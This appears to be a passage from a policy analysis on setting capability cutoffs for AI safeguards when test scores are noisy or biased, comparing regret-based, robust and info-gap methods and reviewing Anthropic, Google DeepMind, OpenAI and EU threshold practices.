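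The running example has the same difficulty. If k is 3 and the score is 49, then by the theorem the regulator should ignore the bias and do nothing. But a regulator who treats the 49 as free of noise will conclude that the true ability is between 46 and 52, for which the best partial response is 0.33. Neither regulator is mistaken, because the first wants a rule that works well over many tests and the second wants the best decision about this model. A regulator that publishes its cutoff before testing has good reason to take the first view, since the point of publishing is to prevent changes after the result.

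### Unease about randomizing

Many people would object to a regulator that decided at random whether to restrict a dangerous model. Opocher finds it hard to imagine a policymaker who would assign a policy at random to a whole population. Ishihara and Kitagawa consider only all-or-nothing rules, partly because these are easier to administer and treat everyone alike. In their setting, the largest regret under the best all-or-nothing rule isn't much greater than under the best rule overall.

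How much worse the all-or-nothing rule does than the best rule depends on the noise. In the running example with K at 1 and k at 10, its largest expected regret is about 6, compared with 5 for the best rule. If more runs cut the noise from 3 to 0.3, the all-or-nothing rule's figure rises to about 9.2, while the best rule's stays at 5. This is because noise partly randomizes the all-or-nothing rule's decisions, whereas the bias in a precise test can mislead the regulator almost every time.

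Refusing to randomize raises the largest regret by a smaller percentage when missed dangers are much worse than false alarms. If we ignore noise, an all-or-nothing choice for the model that scored 46 raises the largest regret from 4.2 to 6 at K = 1, an increase of 43%. At K = 10, the regulator would require full safeguards, and the largest regret would rise from 11.4 to 14, or 23%.

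## Stress-testing a cutoff across many assumptions

Minimax regret requires bounds on the bias and a single value of K, and people often disagree about both. A company may assume that a test overstates ability and defend a cutoff of 55, while a critic assumes that it understates ability and demands 45. Manski calls contradictory predictions from different assumptions "dueling certitudes" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. A regulator can look for a cutoff that does tolerably well under either assumption, without deciding which is right.

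### Robust decision-making

Researchers at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision-making. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, designed it for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely each possibility is or how to value the outcomes. Capability tests involve all three problems. The method has five steps:

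1. List the candidate policies, the uncertain quantities and the ways people might judge success, and build a model that connects them.
2. Use a computer to run each policy through hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions.
3. Find the combinations in which each policy does much worse than the alternatives.
4. Revise the policies to fix those failures, and run them again.
5. Choose signposts, which are observable signs that a policy is about to fail, and decide in advance how to respond to them.

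Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed policy did well in enough of the simulated futures. The policy they chose sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts its measures every year to meet them, unless the cost gets too high. It did well under four ways of valuing the results. They then asked RAND experts to invent surprises, added these to the model and tested the policy again. It still failed in some futures, which they described so that decision-makers would know what risks they were accepting.

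We can do a small version by hand for the running example. A model that scores 46 would need safeguards under a cutoff of either 42 or 46, so that score doesn't help us choose between them. The table below therefore shows the largest regret across every score a model might get. If the bias is b, a model exactly at the danger limit scores 50 + b, so a regulator who knew the bias would put the cutoff there. Ignoring noise, the largest regret is the distance between the actual cutoff and 50 + b, multiplied by K if the cutoff is too high.

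| Bias | K | Cutoff 42 | Cutoff 46 | Cutoff 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| −10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| −5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| −5 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 or 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| +5 | 1 or 10 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| +10 | 1 or 10 | 18 | 14 | 10 |

For example, if the bias is −5 and the cutoff is 50, a model that scores just under 50 has a true ability of almost 55. The regulator takes no action, and the regret is 5 at K = 1 and 50 at K = 10.

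None of the three cutoffs is best in every row. A cutoff of 42 does badly when the test overstates ability by a lot, and 50 does very badly when the test understates ability and K is 10. The table also shows people who disagree about K when their disagreement matters. If they could establish that the test doesn't understate ability, 50 would be the best of the three in every remaining row, so they could choose it without agreeing on K.

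The best cutoff still depends on which assumptions go into the table. At K = 10, a cutoff of 42 has the smallest maximum regret, 20. If the analyst drops the −10 row as implausible, 46 becomes the best choice, with a maximum regret of 14, compared with 18 for 42. Using average regret doesn't avoid this problem. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, compares policies by both their largest and their average regret. An unweighted average treats every row as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities the method was supposed to avoid.

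An example with two unknowns and a simple formula can be worked out by hand. A computer becomes useful when the model also includes factors such as the number of attackers, how much harm safeguards prevent and how quickly tokens get cheaper, because a policy may then fail only when several of these go wrong together. Algorithms can search the results for these combinations. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes the method as using computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

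### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for cases in which nobody can say how large an error might be. The regulator makes a best guess at the bias, g, and decides on the largest loss it will accept. The robustness of a cutoff is then the largest error in the guess that the regulator can be sure of surviving:

robustness = the largest α for which the loss is acceptable at every bias from g − α to g + α

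The regulator chooses the cutoff with the greatest robustness. Suppose it guesses that the bias is zero, sets K at 10 and accepts a loss of up to 20. With a cutoff of 42, the loss stays within 20 as long as the bias is between −10 and +12. The nearer end of that range is 10 points from the guess, so the robustness is 10. With a cutoff of 46, the range is −6 to +16 and the robustness is 6.

| Largest acceptable loss | Robustness of cutoff 42 | Robustness of cutoff 46 |
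|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 (bias from −9 to +2) | 5 (bias from −5 to +6) |
| 20 | 10 (bias from −10 to +12) | 6 (bias from −6 to +16) |

The regulator should therefore choose 42 if it accepts a loss of 20 but 46 if it accepts only 10. Oddly, the stricter loss limit leads to the more lenient cutoff, because a cutoff of 42 can cause a loss of 8 from false alarms even when the guess is right. A small error in the guess could then push the loss past 10.

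Ben-Haim (2010) uses reversals of this kind to show that info-gap theory differs from choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose the regulator knows that the bias could be as large as 10 points either way and can't accept a loss above 10, but neither cutoff can guarantee that. A regulator using info-gap theory would choose 46, because it keeps the loss to 10 or less under larger errors than 42 does. A regulator using a worst-case rule would choose 42, because its largest possible loss is 20, compared with 60 for 46. The info-gap choice makes sense if all losses above 10 are equally bad, as they might be for a firm that any such loss would bankrupt. It makes less sense if some of those losses are much worse than others, as with a weapon that could kill a hundred people or a million.

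### The dispute over the best guess

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap theory for almost two decades. Sniedovich (2007) proves in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that the theory is a special case of maximin, the worst-case rule. Ben-Haim accepts that one can always describe the method that way, but replies that real decision-makers can't adjust their beliefs about the largest possible error to make the two rules agree.

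A more serious objection for a regulator is that the method considers the worst case only near a guess. The search moves outward from the guess and stops at the first unacceptable result, so it ignores how a cutoff performs further away. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, argues that if the guess may be wildly wrong, there is no reason to expect the truth to be near it.

In the running example, the regulator's guess about the bias can change which cutoff is more robust. With an acceptable loss of 20, a cutoff of 42 is more robust than 46 if the regulator guesses that the bias is zero. If the guess is +8, the robustness of 42 falls to 4 and that of 46 rises to 8. The guess doesn't change the range of acceptable bias for either cutoff, and both ranges are 22 points wide.

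Ben-Haim replies that the analysis considers larger and larger errors without setting a limit in advance, so it isn't local. He says it doesn't assume that the guess is right, because its purpose is to find how wrong the guess can be. He adds that, under certain conditions, the more robust choice is also more likely to give an acceptable result, even if nobody knows the probabilities.

Those conditions matter a lot. If the bias follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 6, a cutoff of 42 keeps the loss within 20 about 93% of the time, compared with about 84% for 46, so the more robust cutoff is safer. But if the curve is really centered on +8 and the regulator still guesses zero, it will choose 42, which keeps the loss within 20 only 75% of the time, compared with 90% for 46.

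How the regulator measures error can also change which cutoff it prefers. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger on this point. Suppose the regulator thinks the test could overstate ability by three times as much as it could understate it, and widens the range of biases accordingly. With a guess of zero bias and an acceptable loss of 20, it would then prefer a cutoff of 46 to one of 42.

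Sniedovich's objection is hard to answer for capability tests, because a guess of zero often means only that nobody knows which of two opposite errors is larger. The regulator can at least repeat the calculation with other guesses. Here 42 is the more robust choice for any guess between −10 and +3, so the regulator only needs to decide whether the test overstates ability by more than 3 points. But a regulator that tries many guesses is already doing most of what robust decision-making involves.

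### Cutoffs that move with the evidence

A regulator that can't find a good fixed cutoff can publish a starting cutoff and state what evidence would change it. For example, it could start at 42, raise the cutoff if an uplift trial shows that the test overstates ability, and lower it if better elicitation shows that the test understates ability. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend building such mechanisms into a policy from the start. For climate change, they propose a "safety valve" that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive.

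Suppose a decision covers one year and losses build up evenly. After six months, a study measures the bias exactly, and the regulator moves the cutoff to the right place. If the bias could be anywhere from −10 to +10, the largest regrets are:

| Policy | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 42 | 18 | 20 |
| Stay at 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Start at 42, then correct | 9 | 10 |
| Start at 50, then correct | 5 | 50 |

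Starting at 42 and correcting later does better than either fixed cutoff at both values of K. Someone who is sure that K is 1 should start at 50, but people who can't agree on K might settle on starting at 42, since it does reasonably well at both values.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new applications, which is a reason to start leniently. That seems reasonable when the harms are small and people notice them quickly. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues the opposite for the most advanced models, because the harm could be severe and there would be little time to respond. Starting strictly need not prevent learning, since researchers can still study a model without its safeguards, as they did in the laboratory trial.

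Companies would find it hard to plan around a cutoff that keeps changing. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates markets in which companies adapt to regulation. A regulator that learned from experience reduced harm compared with fixed rules that companies could calculate, but it also changed its rules more often than any other type of regulator. The paper cautions that this regulator may have had too little training and that its goals didn't fully include stability.

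The signposts can also be wrong or late. Mengesha notes that false alarms create pressure to relax a policy, and missed signals let harm build up. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, notes that when everyone involved keeps information secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is time to act. If the signpost is a successful attack, the regulator learns that the cutoff was too high only after the harm has occurred.

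### Steps that can't be undone

An adaptive cutoff works only if the regulator can still act on what it learns. If a company runs a model on its own servers, a regulator that discovers a danger after six months can require safeguards for the rest of the year. But once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or someone steals them, nobody can recall the copies. At K = 10, the largest regret then returns from 10 to 20 for the strict start and from 50 to 100 for the lenient one.

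Irreversibility works like a higher loss ratio. If the regulator wrongly holds back a model's weights, it can correct the mistake after six months, but if it wrongly lets the company publish them, the harm continues for the whole year. The harm from a wrong release lasts twice as long as the harm from a wrong hold, so the loss ratio becomes 2K. Under the all-or-nothing rule from the previous section, with a possible bias of 10 points either way, the cutoff falls from 50 to 46.7 at K = 1 and from 41.8 to 41.0 at K = 10. The change is smaller at K = 10 because the cutoff is already close to its minimum of 40. If people went on misusing the weights for three years, the ratio would be 6K and the cutoff at K = 1 would be 42.9.

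This suggests separate cutoffs for selling a model and publishing its weights. At K = 1, a model that scores 48 could go on sale without extra safeguards while the company waits for the study before publishing the weights. Waiting can also do permanent harm, but it leaves the company the option of publishing later, and publishing can't be undone.

### Uses in AI governance

Few people have applied these methods to AI, and nobody seems to have published work that uses them to set a capability cutoff. The 2026 project proposal says its author knows of nobody using computers to explore large numbers of scenarios for AI governance. *Rebooting AI Governance*, another proposal, also recommends methods for deep uncertainty. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the field's most underused tools.

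The closest attempts mostly use written scenarios. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to rewrite scenarios to include a proposed policy and then evaluate the results. This can cover many more scenarios than people could write, but the evaluations are only as good as the AI's judgment. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and reports that many proposals run into difficulties at this point. Such stories can expose a missing step in a plan, but they can't determine whether a cutoff should be 42 or 46.

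Other work sets out signposts and responses but doesn't run simulations. RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) links specific hazardous abilities of biological AI tools to "if-then" policy responses. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they would commit. A company that failed to act when its trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

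## Safety margins and alert levels on actual tests

In practice, AI companies and lawmakers choose a safety margin and act when a score comes within that distance of the danger limit, which is simpler than calculating regret or running simulations. Factories and testing laboratories have long done the same, and measurement scientists have worked out what a margin of a given width achieves.

### Guard bands

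Suppose a manufacturer may sell a ball bearing only if it wobbles by less than 2 micrometers. About 4.2% of its bearings wobble more than that. Its instrument's error has a standard deviation of 0.25 micrometers, so some bad bearings will pass if it accepts every reading below 2. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, shows how to limit this. To keep the bad bearings that reach customers to at most 0.1% of its output, the manufacturer should accept only readings below about 1.7 micrometers. The gap between that cutoff and the limit is called a guard band.

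The band protects buyers, but the maker now rejects good bearings amounting to about 7.5% of its output. A wider band would lower the buyers' risk and raise the maker's. OIML treats the balance between the two risks as a business or policy decision, like the choice of K.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. Suppose police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before fining them, and their radar has a standard deviation of 2%. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, they should fine only drivers whose reading is at least 107 km/h. If the harm from each kind of error is fixed, the expected-loss rule implies that police who require 99.9% certainty consider a wrongful fine 999 times as bad as letting a speeder go.

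A common default is a margin of two standard deviations, which leaves at most a 2.3% chance that an accepted item is over the limit. In the running example, where the noise is 3 points, the margin is 6 points. A regulator who mainly fears missed dangers would exempt only models that score below 44, while one who mainly fears false alarms would require safeguards only above 56. The model that scored 46 would therefore need safeguards only under the first regulator. If the harm from each kind of error is fixed, regardless of how far the model is from the limit, each regulator is treating the error it fears as about 43 times worse than the other error.

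### Why a guard band doesn't cover bias

These calculations start after the laboratory has corrected every significant bias it knows about. OIML's formulas for the width of the band include a term for uncertainty but none for remaining bias.

Laboratories can often check for bias directly. In one of the guide's examples, a laboratory tests livestock for the steroid nandrolone, which has a limit of 2.00 micrograms per liter. The laboratory adds a known amount of the drug to ten clean samples and measures them. It finds no significant bias and a standard deviation of 0.20, so it treats any sample that reads 2.37 or higher as suspect. AI testers can't make this check, because they have no model whose real-world danger they already know. An uplift trial comes closest, but it is slow and may itself be biased.

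If the regulator can't correct the bias, it can widen the band by the largest bias it thinks possible. In the running example, it would add 10 points to the 6 for noise. A regulator guarding against missed dangers would then exempt only models that score below 34, while one guarding against false alarms would require safeguards only above 66. Averaging a hundred runs would narrow the gap between these cutoffs from 32 points to about 21, but no number of runs could bring it below 20. For models that score between the cutoffs, the regulator has to decide which error it would rather risk.

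### Margins in compute and months

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, measured its safety margin in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from further training and better tools. It aimed to set the warning level so that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

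Much of this sixfold margin covered growth between tests. A model just below the warning level could grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below the danger limit. That remaining factor had to cover everything else, including weak elicitation. If a test score rises by 3 points with each doubling of effective compute, the full margin is worth about 7.8 points and the remaining factor about 1.8. The margin made no allowance for a test that overstates ability.

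Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 and later moved away from fixed test results. Anterola and colleagues report that the April 2026 version of its policy no longer names in advance the tests that would show a model has crossed a chemical or biological threshold. It calls instead for a compelling argument that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Such an argument can allow for errors in both directions, which a fixed margin in compute could not. But outsiders can no longer tell beforehand what score would lead to safeguards.

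### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to a danger limit, which Google calls a critical capability level. For each level, the company sets an alert threshold to flag when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, Google examines it more closely and draws up a response plan.

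The framework doesn't give the size of this margin, but its purpose suggests how to calculate one:

alert threshold = danger limit − (expected gain per month × months until the next assessment)

If scores rise by 1.5 points a month and the next assessment is four months away, the alert threshold in the running example is 44. The model that scored 46 would trigger it.

This works only if progress is fairly steady. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, the best average was only 16 steps two months before a model first finished. An alert threshold based on average steps would have had to be 16 or lower, half the length of the attack, to give any warning before the first completion.

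Google also allows in other ways for tests that understate a model's abilities. It tries to test models with the tools and computing power that people are likely to use, and it notes that others may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. AI research is an exception, because Google doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. For the AI research threshold, it can also look at how much its models speed up its own work, which avoids some of the problems of a proxy test.

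The framework also lets Google DeepMind change the alert threshold if a model reaches it but closer study shows that the model's abilities are still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. The company can also adjust the threshold if faster progress has made the margin too small. Raising the threshold is reasonable if the test overstates ability, but the company then makes the correction after seeing a result it may not like. The correction may also be too large for the next model.

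An alternative is to run a better test. Under the framework's first version, from 2024, if a model reached an evaluation threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind could pause or introduce more precise early warning tests. A more precise test helps if noise caused the alarm, but one that uses the same kind of task will probably have much the same bias.

In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe risks. These lower limits are for lesser harms, so they don't add a margin for measurement error to the higher limits. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new levels but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

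### The EU Code's safety margin

The EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do. They must then apply a margin that is "appropriate" for each risk and takes account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

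- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example if testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, or in light of how accurate similar assessments have been
- the safeguards, for example if someone gets around them or switches them off

Most of these examples are reasons to be stricter, but the accuracy of earlier assessments could count in either direction. If uplift trials showed that earlier tests had overstated what novices could do, a company could use that record to argue for a smaller margin. The Code doesn't mention setting the cutoff above the danger limit when the evidence of overstatement is strong enough, and it would be odd to call that a safety margin.

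Companies must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. They must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if, for example, extra computation makes a model materially more capable. A margin for later improvements therefore mainly has to last until the next update. If scores rise by 1.5 points a month, the margin would have to be 9 points to last six months, plus any allowance for errors in the test.

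| Policy | Size of the margin | Direction of error it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold effective compute | Understatement and later progress only |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No figure | Mostly understatement and later progress, but the company can raise the alert threshold |
| EU Code | No figure | Mostly understatement and later progress, but past accuracy could count either way |

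### A proposed floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a much more specific rule, a minimum standard or "floor" that all AI companies would share. At its lowest level, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack in The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. Every model would get 100 million tokens per attempt and be tested with the same software, and the company would have to fix the number of attempts in advance.

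They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for estimating a success rate from a small number of attempts, to decide whether a rate is distinguishable from zero. At the usual 95% level, the lower end is the true success rate at which a model would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. If a model never succeeds, the lower end is zero. The floor applies when the lower end is above zero.

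| Model | Release | Full completions | 95% interval for the true rate | Safeguards under the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0/10 | 0 to 31% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0/15 | 0 to 22% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0/10 | 0 to 31% | No |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0/10 | 0 to 31% | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2/10 | 3% to 56% | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6/10 | 26% to 88% | Yes |

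Anterola and colleagues use the interval so that the decision won't depend on a single noisy result, but it doesn't have that effect. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end is

1 − 0.975^(1/10) = 0.25%

which is already above zero. It would still be above zero after one success in a thousand attempts. A model that could never finish the attack would never succeed, so a single genuine success is enough to show that the rate isn't zero. The rule therefore amounts to requiring safeguards after one completion, and the interval adds nothing to it.

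That may still be a sensible rule. No model released before 2026 had finished the attack, so the first completion marked a real change. Anterola and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a particular rate such as 5%, which someone would have to defend. But the number of attempts has much the same effect as choosing a rate. The table shows how likely a model is to trigger the rule:

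| True completion rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

A model has an even chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts if its true rate is 6.7%, and in a hundred attempts if its true rate is 0.7%. Choosing the number of attempts therefore also sets how dangerous a model can be before the rule is likely to catch it. A company that could choose the number itself would have a reason to choose a small one.

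### Who has to prove what

A model that fails all ten attempts could have a true success rate of up to about 31%. Anterola and colleagues list the rates for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but the completion counts can't establish rates that low, because a model with a true rate of 5% would fail ten attempts in a row 60% of the time.

The floor nevertheless treats a model with no completions as one that doesn't need safeguards. Other rules based on the same results would give different answers:

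| Rule | Models that need safeguards |
|---|---|
| The lower end of the interval is above zero (the proposed floor) | GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview |
| The lower end is above 5% | Mythos Preview |
| The upper end is not below 5% | All six |

If the regulator has to show that a model's success rate is above 5%, GPT-5.5 doesn't need safeguards, because the lower end of its interval is about 2.5%. Three completions in ten attempts would have been enough to require them. Every model in the table, even GPT-4o, needs safeguards if the company has to show that the rate is below 5%. The proposed floor still puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, even though it requires only one success as proof.

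The rule that puts the burden on the company is too strict when there are only ten attempts, because no model could pass it. GPT-4o averaged fewer than two of the 32 steps (with only 10 million tokens), so it is very unlikely to finish the attack 31% of the time, which is the upper end of the range for ten failures. A regulator could accept the number of steps completed as evidence, or it could ask for more attempts. A company would need 72 attempts without a success to bring the upper end below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%. At AISI's figure of about $85 per attempt for Claude Opus 4.6, that would cost about $6,100 or $31,000, so cost is a weak reason to let a company rely on ten failures.

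More attempts don't remove bias, however. A tester could stop each attempt at 10 million tokens, which was too few for any model AISI had tested to finish. A thousand failures would then put the upper end of the interval below 0.4%. But that interval applies only to attempts with that token budget, and the model might succeed with a larger one.

Fixing the budget at 100 million tokens makes companies' results comparable, but some models may do better with more. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this, so they make the budget part of the rule. Scores may also be too high, because nobody defends the simulated network. Even if Mythos Preview had finished 600 of 1,000 attempts, with an interval from about 57% to 63%, its success rate against a defended company might be well outside that range.

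The lowest level of the floor also no longer distinguishes among the leading models. The newest have finished the harder Zero Energy network in every completed run. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for models that find and exploit real software flaws or break into well-defended targets on their own. For software flaws, they suggest a test with 1,507 real examples, on which the best models succeeded about 20% of the time. They don't give a cutoff for it, so people would still have to argue about which success rate is dangerous at that level.

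### When margins add up

Several people usually work on an assessment, and each may add a safety margin without knowing that others have done the same. Suppose experts think danger starts at a score of 50 but set the cutoff at 44 to be safe. The testers subtract another 6 points in case they haven't drawn out the model's full ability, and a committee subtracts 6 more to allow for noise. Each margin seems reasonable, but together they lower the cutoff to 32.

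If the three errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they are unlikely all to be large and in the same direction. An equally cautious margin for all three together would then be √(6² + 6² + 6²), or about 10.4 points, which gives a cutoff of 39.6. With the noise and bias assumed for the expected-loss rule, that cutoff makes sense if K is about 60, meaning that a missed danger is treated as 60 times worse than a false alarm. A cutoff of 32 makes sense only if K is about 2,400, and nobody chose that value.

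Adding the margins in full can still be right if the errors may share a cause and go in the same direction, for example because the same rushed team wrote the risk model and ran the tests. The regulator should also subtract any expected gain before the next test in full, because that gain is a predictable shift.

Safety margins can also multiply. Anterola and colleagues outline a floor for biological weapons, but think the data needed to apply it don't yet exist. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their ranges into a distribution for the whole attack. The floor would apply if the increase in an attacker's chance of success exceeded a set level, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile, meaning that a 10% chance of a doubling would be enough.

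This applies the margin once, at the end. The result would be far more cautious if the experts instead gave a 90th-percentile figure for each of three stages and someone multiplied those figures. If the stages were independent and had similar, bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, the product would be at about the 98.7th percentile, so the floor would apply when the chance of a doubling was only about 1.3%. With fixed costs, this raises the implied K from 9 to about 75. If the errors at the three stages always moved together, the product would stay at the 90th percentile.

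Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in additional expected harm from cyberattacks. To bring this below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They stress that the inputs are their own rough judgments.

Their estimate leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, which makes the harm look larger. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders could cancel out all the harm from these attacks, about $18 billion would remain, and exposure could be as high as 5.5%. The estimate also assumes that AI adds attacks only in proportion to the current number of attacks. Anterola and colleagues call this assumption conservative too, but it makes the harm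 look smaller if AI agents can launch attacks without waiting for human criminals.

If both assumptions are labeled "conservative", a regulator can't tell whether to add a margin or remove one. The regulator would need to know the direction and likely size of each assumption's effect on the estimate, and would also need a best estimate without any margin. It could then set a single margin for the whole assessment.

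## How AI companies have decided when results were ambiguous

Several times since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to classify a model without clear evidence of whether it was above or below a danger threshold. In some cases they added safeguards anyway, and in others they judged that the model was still below the threshold. Anthropic has also rewritten some of its thresholds.

### Safeguards without proof

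Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, a model needed stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule it out, as it had for its earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the main safeguards: classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, vetting of users who need an exemption, and controls against theft of the model.

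OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

Both companies were more worried about a missed danger than a false alarm, and the expected-loss rule justifies this under a wide range of assumptions. If each type of error has a fixed loss and K is 10, a 9% chance of danger is enough to justify safeguards. But a company that says only that it can't rule out a danger could mean a 40% chance or a 0.1% chance, and it hasn't said what K it is using.

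The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used leading models from the same summer, but it couldn't show whether these alarms were false. Its results also appeared nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4.

Anthropic didn't apply the safeguards that came with its strict classification as widely as it had thought. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't cover these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, and it revised its earlier risk rating upward once it did.

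### Uplift just below the threshold

Opus 4 and its successors already had ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic had to decide whether they needed more. In its uplift trials, people with Opus 4 did 1.82 times as well as people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, below the threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

A small trial is too imprecise to distinguish an uplift of 1.97 from one of 2. Suppose a hypothetical trial has ten people in each group, the group without a model averages 30 points out of 100, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 12. The table shows what the two results would mean if the trial had no bias, the regulator started with no view about the true uplift, and each error did a fixed amount of harm.

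| Measured uplift | 95% interval | Chance that true uplift is above 2 | K above which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 1.37 to 2.42 | 26% | 2.9 |
| 1.97 | 1.49 to 2.60 | 46% | 1.2 |

Adding no safeguards after a measured uplift of 1.97 would make sense only if missing a danger were barely worse than raising a false alarm. A trial of this size would give a result below 2 about a quarter of the time even if the model's true uplift were 2.2. If the true uplift were 1.97, a trial would need about 2,400 people in each group to show with 95% confidence that it was below 2.

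Small trials can still be useful when the result is far from the threshold. In the same example, a measured uplift of 1.2 would have an interval that ended at about 1.7, which would rule out an uplift of 2. But the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 could easily be chance, and so could the slight fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so that fall doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was safer.

### From fixed tests to an overall argument

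Anthropic moved from fixed tests to an overall argument in February 2026, with the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the current version (Anthropic, 2026), the company explains that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

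The new version also changed Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic had previously committed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

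An overall argument is a sensible way to handle a result like 1.97, because the company can weigh the trial together with other evidence and the decision doesn't depend on a few hundredths of a point. However, outsiders find the decision harder to predict. Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary.

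Anthropic has two biology thresholds, a lower one for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In the February report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below the higher threshold but described the risk as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It rated the other three risks in the report as very low. The uncertainty didn't lead to stricter treatment in this case, since the only precaution Anthropic listed against new kinds of weapons was to keep monitoring what its models could do.

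Anthropic was more cautious with later models. *CB Threat Models*, a digest of the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model had likely crossed the lower threshold. According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met the lower threshold but not the higher one, and introduced protections for both. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

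The gentic.news article argues that gaps in measurement bias companies toward judging that a model has not crossed a threshold. This is true if a company waits for positive evidence of a dangerous ability, because a test that can't detect the ability will never provide that evidence. The article suggests adding intermediate warning levels so that missing evidence would be a reason for caution. Extending the protections before the model reaches the threshold has a similar effect.

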